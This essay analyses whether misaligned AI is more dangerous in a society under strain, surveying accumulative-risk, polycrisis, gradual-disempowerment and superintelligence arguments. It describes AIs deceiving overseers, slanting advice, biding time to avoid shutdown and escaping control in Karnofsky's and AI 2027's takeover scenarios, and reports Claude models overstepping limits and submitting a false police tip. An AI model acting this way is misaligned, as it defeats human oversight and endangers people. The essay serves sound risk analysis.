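# Would misaligned AI be more dangerous in a world already under strain?

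## What the question asks

A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Many researchers worry that such a system, if it were capable enough, could permanently take control of society away from people. Most of their work examines what the system can do, what it tends to do, and whether anyone would catch it in time. Disaster researchers focus more on the place where a disaster strikes, because the same earthquake can do little harm in one city and ruin another. Both groups have reason to ask whether misaligned AI would be more dangerous in a world already short of food, power or working government, and people have answered that question quite differently.

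Suppose a logistics company runs an AI system that plans deliveries for supermarkets and hospitals. In training, the system picked up an unintended goal of getting as much computing power as it can, and it starts renting servers through fake accounts. In a well-functioning country, a bank's fraud team notices the payments within days. The regulator orders the company to switch the system off, the company complies, and deliveries run late for a week while staff plan them by hand.

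The same system might instead run in a country with food riots, rolling blackouts and an election that two candidates say they won. Half the fraud team can't get to work, and two rival ministries send the company contradictory orders. By this time the system also plans the delivery of food rations, because the government had nobody else to do it. Officials leave it running because anyone who switches it off will be blamed for empty shops the next morning.

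A misaligned AI seems more dangerous in the strained country than in the healthy one, but this comparison assumes an AI that a bank's fraud team can catch. The healthy country might do no better against a far more capable system, and both countries would probably stop a much clumsier one.

### The terms

Training can produce unintended goals even when nobody makes an obvious mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

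AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of society and humans cannot take it back. Bengio and colleagues use a wider term, loss of control, for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue copy on a server that nobody can find might count as loss of control but would be far from takeover. In their account, severe loss of control requires a sufficiently capable AI that is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully, and people who deploy it where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree a lot about how likely severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the harmful behaviour first.

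Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, and the AI may do exactly what they want. Misuse is harder to distinguish from takeover if someone instructs an AI system to undermine human control, a possibility Bengio and colleagues also raise.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This is close to an older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) broadly accepts Bostrom's definition but objects that researchers have considered too few of the ways such a catastrophe could happen. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster-reduction office, uses "global catastrophic risk" for less severe events, which could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or alter humanity's course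 but leave recovery possible. It calls the threshold arbitrary and, for comparison, puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around a thousandth of the population. A lasting AI takeover would normally count as existential because people could not reverse it, but most misuse of AI would not, even if it killed a great many people.

Companies have so far reported misaligned behaviour on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

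Such incidents are far from takeover. Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. It had disclosed more serious incidents earlier in the year, from cybersecurity exercises, and even there Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and never tried to conceal evidence. (A company can only report the concealment it detects, so that last finding deserves somewhat less weight.)

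The remaining terms describe the society. Strain is any loss of its capacity to respond to threats, regardless of cause or duration. Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A cascade is a failure that spreads because other parts depend on the part that failed, as when a blackout stops the water pumps and the hospital then has to close. In a polycrisis, several crises interact so that they do more harm together than they would separately. For example, a drought might raise the price of bread while a war closes the port that would have received relief grain.

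A risk factor is something that raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example, and the philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate how much such factors add to the risk. The dispute here is about whether strain is a risk factor for AI catastrophe, a precondition of it, or neither.

### Necessary, aggravating or irrelevant

If strain is necessary for an AI catastrophe, a healthy society would always contain the AI or the people misusing it. If strain is aggravating, a catastrophe can happen in any society but is more likely in a weakened one. If strain is irrelevant, a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not society is strained.

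It helps to write this down. Let $C$ be an AI catastrophe and $S$ a world under strain. The overall probability of catastrophe is

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

Strain is necessary if $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ is zero, aggravating if it is above zero but below $P(C \mid S)$, and irrelevant if the two are equal.

How much we would gain by eliminating strain depends on whether strain is necessary for catastrophe or only makes it more likely, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of a strained world at the critical time is 30%, and the chance of catastrophe in such a world is 6%. If strain is necessary, the total risk is 1.8%, and eliminating strain would reduce it to zero. Suppose instead that strain only makes catastrophe more likely, and the chance of catastrophe in a healthy world is 4%. The total risk is then 4.6%, and eliminating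 strain would reduce it to 4%, or by about an eighth. That reduction would still matter a great deal, but most of the risk would remain, and people would still have to deal with the AI itself.

The strained world is equally dangerous in both versions, so someone who studied only strained societies, however carefully, would find 6% each time. To tell which version was true, they would need the figure for the healthy world.

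The claim that AI risk depends on a weakened world needs different evidence from the claim that a weakened world raises AI risk. A single credible route to takeover in a well-run society would refute the first claim but not the second. Evidence for the second could come from comparing many weakened states that fell to attackers with stronger states that held out. There would also need to be some reason to think that weakness caused the defeats, rather than something that accompanied it, such as an unusually aggressive neighbour. Even then, the comparison would not show that an AI needs weakness, because the attackers were human and an AI might be much stronger than they were.

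The claim that strain is necessary also becomes true by definition if every flaw counts as strain, including every badly secured server and gullible official. Every society has such flaws, so every AI catastrophe would involve some strain. Strain therefore has to mean that a society can do less than it could in ordinary times, so a server that was always badly secured doesn't count.

The three answers leave out the possibility that strain lowers the risk. A country with rolling blackouts may be unable to run large data centres, and a government short of money may buy fewer AI systems. These effects seem unlikely to outweigh everything else in general, but they could in particular cases, and counting only the ways strain helps the AI will overstate how much strain adds to the risk.

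### Where the strain comes from

Harvest failures, wars and pandemics can weaken a society without AI, but AI can also weaken one long before any takeover attempt. Liu and colleagues list geopolitical disruption, unemployment through automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda as examples. They don't expect any of these to lead directly to catastrophe, but they worry that such trends could spur rushed and counterproductive regulation at home, or damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with other dangers, including AI. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls it accumulative risk when smaller harms like these wear down resilience until some trigger causes collapse.

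The chance that a strained world and a dangerous AI occur together depends on what causes the strain. A volcanic eruption that ruins harvests has nothing to do with AI progress, so the chance that it coincides with dangerously capable AI in a given year may be small. Strain from AI tends to arrive together with capable systems, because those systems cause it. Multiplying the chance of a strained world by the chance of a dangerous AI, as if the two were independent, therefore underestimates the danger.

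The remedies differ too. Grain reserves help against a failed harvest whatever AI does, but they do little about propaganda or automated cyberattacks. The remedy for those has to involve the AI systems or the people who deploy them.

Some strain could come partly from AI itself. Liu and colleagues point out that AI-enhanced surveillance could expose nuclear forces that were previously safe from attack, and so upset the balance that deters nuclear states from striking one another. If a war followed, AI would have helped to cause it, although the fighting and the hunger afterwards would look the same as in any other war.

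An AI might also create the weakness on purpose. A system capable of taking over a healthy country might well begin by shutting down its power grid. The country would then be under strain when it fell, but this wouldn't show that the strain was necessary, because the blackout would be part of an attack on a society in good order. The claim that AI catastrophe needs a weakened world is only interesting if it concerns weakness that existed before the attack.

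### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster researchers have a vocabulary for separating the danger from the thing in danger. In the version that Liu and colleagues apply to existential risk, a hazard is the external source of peril. Vulnerability is a weakness within human systems that makes people likelier to succumb. Exposure is the interface between hazard and vulnerability: how much of it there is, and of what kind. Their example is an earthquake, which becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size, and where they stand in an earthquake zone. They write the relationship as a product:

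Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't be used for calculation. It illustrates that the risk would be zero if any factor were zero.

The false police tip shows how the terms apply to AI. The hazard was a model that submitted a form it should not have. The exposure was a public website where anyone could submit a tip. The vulnerability was the chance that detectives would act on the tip, which turned out to be low. Fortune reports that the site's records showed the tip marked as spam and that it never reached the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic. A police force desperate enough to read every tip would have been more vulnerable to the same model.

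Each answer to the question can be stated in this vocabulary. People who think misaligned AI is dangerous only in a strained world are saying that a healthy society has almost no vulnerability, at least to the kind of AI they expect. People who think strain is irrelevant can point to an exception that Liu and colleagues make for a few enormous hazards. For these, they write, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and the only defence is to manage the hazard directly. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable and the shutdown of a simulated universe. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a superhuman AI is a hazard of this kind.

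Strain can affect hazard and exposure as well as vulnerability. In the imaginary country with two governments, the fraud team could not get to work, which is vulnerability. The government had also put the AI in charge of food rations, which is exposure. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that the danger of a deployment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. People decide all of this, and may decide badly in an emergency. Strain could also worsen the hazard if a government at war pressed its AI developers to skip their safety tests.

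Stauffer and colleagues had some trouble classifying AI in this scheme. They asked disaster experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. The ten hazards with the most agreement included deadly pandemics, infrastructure disruption and international armed conflict. Respondents pointed out that the catalogue omitted AI. In their briefing, Stauffer and colleagues treat AI both as a process that could magnify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities and as an existential risk in its own right. Liu and colleagues instead list misaligned AI in their table of vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose.

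The awkwardness is understandable, since the scheme was developed for floods and earthquakes. Unlike an earthquake, a sufficiently capable AI with goals of its own could look for weak points and work to gain more access and permissions, so the size of the hazard partly determines the other two factors. A society's average resilience may then matter less than the resilience of its weakest important part.

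## The view that a weakened society makes AI catastrophe possible

An AI system too limited to defeat a healthy world might still be able to bring down a damaged one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, and Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, both argue for something like this, though neither says that every AI catastrophe needs a weakened society. Many people doubt that anyone will build an AI capable of conquering the world as it is now, but that doubt is less reassuring if a much less capable AI would be enough once the world has weakened.

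### Collapse by accumulation

The usual story about AI and extinction is what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence told to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power stations because they help it make more. Each computer it acquires makes it better at acquiring the next, and nobody is strong enough to stop it. The condition of society has little effect on the outcome in this story.

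Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI wear down resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but the total changes the climate. Researchers usually treat these disruptions, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social problems. She thinks it is a mistake to study them separately from existential risk.

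She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how small harms could add up to a collapse. A perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. It can grow as it spreads, either because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects loop back to where they began. Eventually the whole system may cross a threshold and change abruptly. In one political loop she describes, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.

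In the decisive story, a superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself because it can reach every part of society. The accumulative story involves many AI systems that each disrupt only the parts of society they touch, but the disruptions worsen one another when they interact. Meanwhile, society becomes less able to correct itself. Strain then makes catastrophe possible because a shock that society would once have absorbed now adds to the damage.

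Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario for 2040 that she calls the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, propaganda tailored to each person has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack networked refrigerators and mirrors, at first to steal identities and later to build networks of hijacked devices that attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance, and their citizens censor themselves. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

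Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services, and financial markets, already destabilised by AI, collapse. People riot, and after years of disinformation they are too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications, whose errors used to be minor, start to fail badly. Governments have too much trouble at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

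No AI takes over in this scenario, or even tries to. It also has an odd feature for an illustration of the accumulative hypothesis, which says that a modest trigger is enough once society is fragile. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents isn't modest, and it would be a disaster for a healthy world too. The scenario therefore can't show how much of the collapse came from the years of erosion beforehand. (In its defence, the erosion partly explains how such a large attack became possible.)

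The bigger gap in the argument is the step from collapse to permanent catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), which also sorts risks into decisive and accumulative, mentions an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an existential argument has to explain how a failure becomes permanent when people might still restore what they lost.

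A takeover would supply the missing permanence, because the AI would still be there to stop people from recovering. Bales's model includes that possibility.

### The polycrisis model

Bales begins with a world fairly favourable to humans. Many governments and companies hold power, and none can ignore all the others. AI speeds up change, but people can still keep up if they use AI tools and build more agile institutions. AI agents are common, but none pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does. He also assumes that AI matches or surpasses people at many tasks and spreads through the economy and the military. He doesn't defend these assumptions, and he drops them for the last stage of the argument because he is asking what such a world could become.

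The model consists of three claims, which he labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. He only wants to show that each is plausible enough to investigate, and compares himself to NASA engineers who list the ways a mission could fail without claiming that it will.

HARMS says that AI will do several kinds of damage. Bales discusses cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. He notes that the WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A rich country can absorb many losses of that size, so such harms won't simply add up to an existential catastrophe.

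INTERACTION is the claim that they don't simply add up. If $H$ is the expected harm and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the separate sources of harm, then

$$H(a_1, \dots, a_n) \gg H(a_1) + \dots + H(a_n)$$

Bales gives a few examples of one specific harm contributing to another, such as cyberattacks that leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, but he relies mainly on a more general mechanism. Some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to challenges of any kind, so all the other harms do more damage. He describes four ways this could happen.

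Bales argues that AI could break the social contract, drawing on recent books by Peter Turchin and by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality rises, more people try to join the elite, partly to avoid falling behind and partly for a share of its power. Many fail and turn against the elite, with support from a public that inequality has alienated. The conflict can lead to chronic unrest or coup attempts, and the state becomes less able to do its job.

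AI could also exhaust society's capacity to deal with harms, since each one takes money, staff and attention. At the worst points of the COVID-19 pandemic, the British health system had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can also cause fatigue, with defeatism and badly functioning institutions leaving a society unable to use the resources it still has.

Elites might fail to act because the harms don't reach them. The closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and riots matter less inside a gated community. So rich people may be slow to notice what AI is doing and have little reason to stop it, although they hold much of the power needed to do so.

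Finally, the public could become less well informed. Disinformation gives people false beliefs and makes them distrust reliable sources, while AI changes society so fast that even careful people struggle to keep up. Both make it harder for people to agree on what is happening, and therefore on how to respond.

The evidence for these four mechanisms is uneven. Exhaustion has the best support, because COVID-19 showed it happening in a rich country with a working government. The argument about the social contract depends on broad theories of history. On public knowledge, Bales says disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far, though he thinks better AI could change that.

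CATASTROPHE is the claim that the interacting harms could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales sees three main ways this could happen. In the first, a few people, companies or states gain extreme power and keep it. In the second, which he calls systemic control loss, competition pushes organisations to delegate more and more decisions to AI, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Those systems might serve narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP, a worry the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. The third is AI takeover.

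### Why takeover gets easier

The traditional arguments that AI might take over assume it will be both extremely capable, so that it can win, and extremely power-seeking, so that it tries despite the danger of failure. One can reasonably doubt that AI will be either. Bales thinks these doubts are less plausible for a society in polycrisis than for society as it now stands.

This is partly because the AI could start much closer to its goal. If a few actors hold most of the power, the AI systems working for them may have a great deal of it from the start. If organisations have delegated control widely, AI systems may hold almost all the power in society without having tried to take it, and a group of them might need to do very little to take full control. Bales suggests the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent for how concentrated power can be easier to seize. An AI in that position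 doesn't need to be as capable to succeed, and it doesn't need to want power as badly to try, because trying is less risky.

A simple calculation shows how the lower risk matters. Suppose a successful takeover is worth $G$ to the AI, a failed attempt costs it $L$, and the chance of success is $p$. If the AI weighs risks in the ordinary way, it will try when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

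An AI with a 1% chance of taking over has to value winning 99 times as much as it fears losing for an attempt to be worthwhile, compared with 4 times as much if its chance is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI that would behave well in a stronger society might attempt a takeover in a weakened one, even if its goals were the same.

Bales's other reason is that people who have lost control of their institutions, and much of their capacity to deal with problems, are less likely to recognise a takeover attempt, agree that they need to resist it, find a workable plan and carry it out together.

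He then says that this bolsters the existing arguments for takeover, but that none of it "provides an independent argument for takeover". Someone who is sure that AI systems will never seek power can accept everything he says about polycrisis and still not worry about takeover. But it gives more reason to worry to anyone who thinks that AI systems might seek power but would lose, because some of the systems that would lose today could win against a weakened society. Those systems could succeed only if society were under strain, even if a more capable AI could succeed without it.

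This argument has two parts, and only the first is about weakness. The first is that lost capacity makes a society more vulnerable. The second is that concentrated power and delegated control increase its exposure, which can happen even in a rich, orderly country. Bales accepts that systemic control loss could happen without a polycrisis, although he thinks a polycrisis makes it more likely. A famine or a war would matter to the second part only if it led people to hand more control to AI, as with the government that let an AI system plan its food rations because nobody else could.

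### Spirals and gradual disempowerment

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on the Strange Cities blog, tries to answer a question about such stories: "if something gets bad enough, why don't people just stop it?" It proposes that some threats damage the capacity to respond to them. Organised criminals who want to control a city intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and build a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, so they face less resistance after each success. A threat can damage its victims' ability to understand the problem, act on it or work together against it, and this usually leaves them more exposed to other threats as well. For example, HIV destroys the immune system, so infections that would otherwise be minor can kill.

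The spiral typically becomes irreversible long before it ends. A country at war, for example, may lose the industry it needs to make weapons while it still has an army and a government. If AI takeover followed this pattern, people would lose their last chance to prevent it while they still had considerable power, perhaps without realising it.

The essay suggests that most existential risk, including most AI risk, would look something like this, though it admits "We don't have a tight argument". The reasoning is roughly that humanity has a fair amount of control now and doesn't want a catastrophe, so it would have to lose control at some point, and a gradual loss is easier to imagine than a sudden one. The essay makes an exception for the most extreme cases of sudden AI self-improvement.

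This account of how societies fall is plausible, but it gives only limited support to the idea that they must be weak beforehand. HIV infects healthy people, and an AI that shut down a healthy country's power grid could similarly start a spiral. Earlier strain would still matter, because a strained society starts closer to the point of no return and has less time to notice the problem.

Gradual disempowerment sounds similar to the collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but institutions keep working while they stop answering to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces humans in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, even if no AI seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation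 of local decisions to delegate, which are often rational for whoever makes them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, citizens could permanently lose control of their country even as its economy grew, crime fell, public services improved and it coped better than ever with floods and blackouts.

### How far the arguments go

Kasirzadeh and Bales both argue that their scenarios are plausible, but neither gives a probability. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but she leaves quantification and computer simulations to future work. Bales says he hasn't shown that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not. His argument also requires all three of its claims to be true. With made-up probabilities of 90% for HARMS, 50% for INTERACTION given HARMS, and 5% for CATASTROPHE given both, the chance of all three would be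 a little over 2%. A 2% chance of existential catastrophe would be alarming, but the example shows that individually plausible steps can have a fairly small combined probability.

Bales also leaves out most of AI's benefits because he is interested in the worst scenarios, where he expects the harms to dominate. He acknowledges that AI might help cyber defence more than attack, help people detect disinformation, or make governments more effective. Focusing on the worst scenarios is a sensible way to look for failures, but it can't establish whether AI will weaken society on balance. His argument shows that takeover would be easier if AI had badly weakened society, but not how likely that is.

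Most of the strain in both papers comes from AI itself, so neither directly addresses a harvest failure or an ordinary war. Some of Bales's mechanisms should still apply to such crises. COVID-19 exhausted hospitals even though AI didn't cause it, and inequality and propaganda can also do damage without AI. The argument about concentrated and delegated power is harder to apply, since a drought would give AI systems power only if people responded by putting them in charge. Neither paper tries to calculate whether several outside crises could together overload a society's response.

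A different objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat the public almost as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able than others to absorb job losses. I find this persuasive, particularly against the 2040 scenario, in which AI eliminates nearly 40% of jobs but large-scale unrest begins only after a blackout.

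Resistance wouldn't necessarily make society safer, though. Jedlička thinks that it could turn violent and that nobody can predict the outcome, and a country fighting over AI is also under strain.

Crisis might also make people warier of AI, and so harder to take over. Bales raises this objection in a footnote, but he doubts that the extra wariness would leave people better off overall, because a polycrisis undermines society's capacity to address challenges. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to think the wariness might come too late. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), she compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile.

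The comparison works best for erosion that people can't see. Mass unemployment and constant cyberattacks would be hard to miss, and voters might demand action while their governments could still take it. Bales allows for something like this in another footnote, where he says dramatic AI accidents could encourage careful regulation and so reduce other harms. His reply is therefore more convincing about the late stages of a polycrisis, when a frightening accident might only add to regulators' workload, than about the early stages, when regulators still function and the accident could make society safer.

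## The view that a superhuman AI would win in any world

Bales wrote partly for readers who doubt that an AI could defeat society as it stands. Yudkowsky and Soares do not share that doubt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect sufficiently smart AIs to develop goals that conflict with ours, and they expect an artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, to win that conflict easily. If they are right, full granaries and a reliable power grid would do little to help humanity.

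### Finding a route

The amateur can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. The argument that a superintelligence would win has the same form. An AI needs only one route to power, so people defending a society have to block them all. An AI that far surpasses people at planning, science and persuasion will probably find routes that nobody thought to block. A bank's fraud team could catch the delivery-planning AI imagined earlier because its payments looked like fraud. A much better planner would have made payments that looked normal, or persuaded the company to buy it the servers. Weak institutions leave more routes open, but an extra route adds little for an AI that already has several.

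Such an AI could also create a crisis as part of its attack, such as a deliberate blackout. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* retells the story from the second part of the book, in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. The AI expects people to turn to it for cures.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people can't learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. He compares the problem to space probes. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The engineers had planned for mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so it could never receive another update to correct the error.

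Developers can experiment on weaker AIs, but Yudkowsky replies that every safe experiment involves an AI that couldn't kill everyone, and people then have to trust that the results hold for one that could. He says you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. A commenter on the essay objects that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, which can't be determined from the essay's arguments. That seems right, because the examples of space probes and loans show that lessons can fail to carry over but don't show how often lessons about AI will.

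The world's condition can still matter when there is only one try. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along its borders before the Second World War. French generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, leaving time to move troops there. The Germans came through too fast, and France fell. With more troops near the Ardennes, France might have held. The defender's condition matters more when there is no second chance, unless the attacker is so strong that no preparation would help. The claim that AI would win in any world therefore depends on how far ahead the AI is.

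### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could win without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AIs with roughly human abilities and asks how many there would be. He takes rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first such AI takes $10^{30}$ calculations, and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then run it for

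$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

This is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. That would be over a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5–10% the size of the world's workforce. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

People could still try to switch the computers off, so the AIs would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that they might use promises, deception or threats to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AIs might also fake the records on a company's servers to appear hard at work for it. Most would behave well until they were ready, much as people planning a revolution avoid small, doomed attacks on the government. Keeping the number of AIs low might not help,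 because a single escaped AI could rent computers and multiply with little competition.

Karnofsky's view is nearly the opposite of Kasirzadeh's. He thinks civilisation is robust, because it went through two world wars and didn't seem to come close to collapse. If unemployment and propaganda were the worst things AI could cause, he would probably still be working on global poverty. He worries about misaligned AI because he thinks it could defeat even a robust civilisation.

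His argument assumes that the AIs all coordinate against people, and he deliberately leaves aside why they would. If half of them reliably sided with humans, the balance of numbers would be very different. The number of AIs also depends on computing power, so a world under strain could have fewer of them.

### A takeover during a boom

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover in a world that keeps getting richer. The scenario is a best guess about the future, informed by trends and about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model at 30 to 50 times human speed. If it used all its computing power this way, the copies would do the work of 125 to 210 million people, which is not far from Karnofsky's figure.

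By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned. Researchers find worrying but inconclusive evidence of the misalignment. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

The President and OpenBrain's leaders formally hold the power, but they rely more and more on Agent-5, which gives them better and faster advice than any human could. Cabinet officials, military leaders and members of Congress talk to it for hours a day. It slants its advice, arranges favours between politicians and makes sure that reassuring evidence reaches the committee. It does this without mind control, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical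 corporate lobbyist.

In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, using the disruption as a pretext, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. Politics becomes friendlier and the economy grows extremely fast. Many people lose their jobs, but governments advised by Agent-5 handle the change so well, and pay so generously, that people are happy to be replaced. By the end of 2028, AI-run industrial zones are making a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to share power, and a joint successor replaces them. By 2029 the successor has cured most diseases and ended poverty. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

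Prosperity helps the AI in several ways in this scenario. Investors pay for the factories and robots that later replace the people it needs to run power stations and repair machines. Each good month gives officials another reason to trust it. People who have lost their jobs have little reason to riot. Earlier warnings about AI-made weapons and market crashes haven't come true, so hardly anyone listens to new ones.

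But the two militaries also act out of fear, giving AI control of weapons because each believes the other is about to overtake it. The boom is a better explanation for the public's acceptance of the AI than for the generals'.

### What the forecasters have revised

The scenario's pace has held up better than many people expected. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach these abilities, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. The update also noted some misses, such as that China had apparently not merged its leading AI projects, which happens in the scenario in mid-2026.

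Then the forecasts became much more aggressive. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had also underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

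This is fairly strong evidence that a gap between AI and human researchers could open quickly. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. Nobody can yet check whether officials would come to trust an AI like Agent-5, or whether robot factories would multiply so fast.

### Would a calm world hand over more?

A calm, rich world might be better at resisting a takeover but also more willing to give AI control. Suppose for simplicity that takeover requires people to hand over a good deal of control first. If $H$ is that handover and $W$ is the state of the world, then

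$$P(C \mid W) = P(H \mid W)\,P(C \mid H, W)$$

If a strained world has a 40% chance of handing over control to AI, and a takeover follows half the time, the total risk is 20%. A calm world might resist better, so that a takeover follows only 30% of the time, but have an 80% chance of handing over control. Its total risk would be 24%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strain could lower the risk of a takeover even while making people worse at fighting one.

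It is hard to say whether real people would behave like this. In *AI 2027* itself, the stock market is booming in the summer of 2027, but 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. The public mellows only after AI has visibly improved people's lives. A country that got rich from oil would not have that reason to trust AI, while a country in crisis might come to trust an AI that ended a famine. So trust probably depends more on whether AI seems to be working than on whether times are good.

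Calm has one danger that a crisis lacks, because people may see little reason for caution without the accidents that Bales thinks might encourage careful regulation. In the scenario, people relax because the disasters they were warned about never came. But a desperate government may hand over control because it has no alternative. The claim that prosperity makes the handover easier is plausible when AI creates the prosperity, but rather weak as a general rule about rich countries.

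### What would make the view wrong

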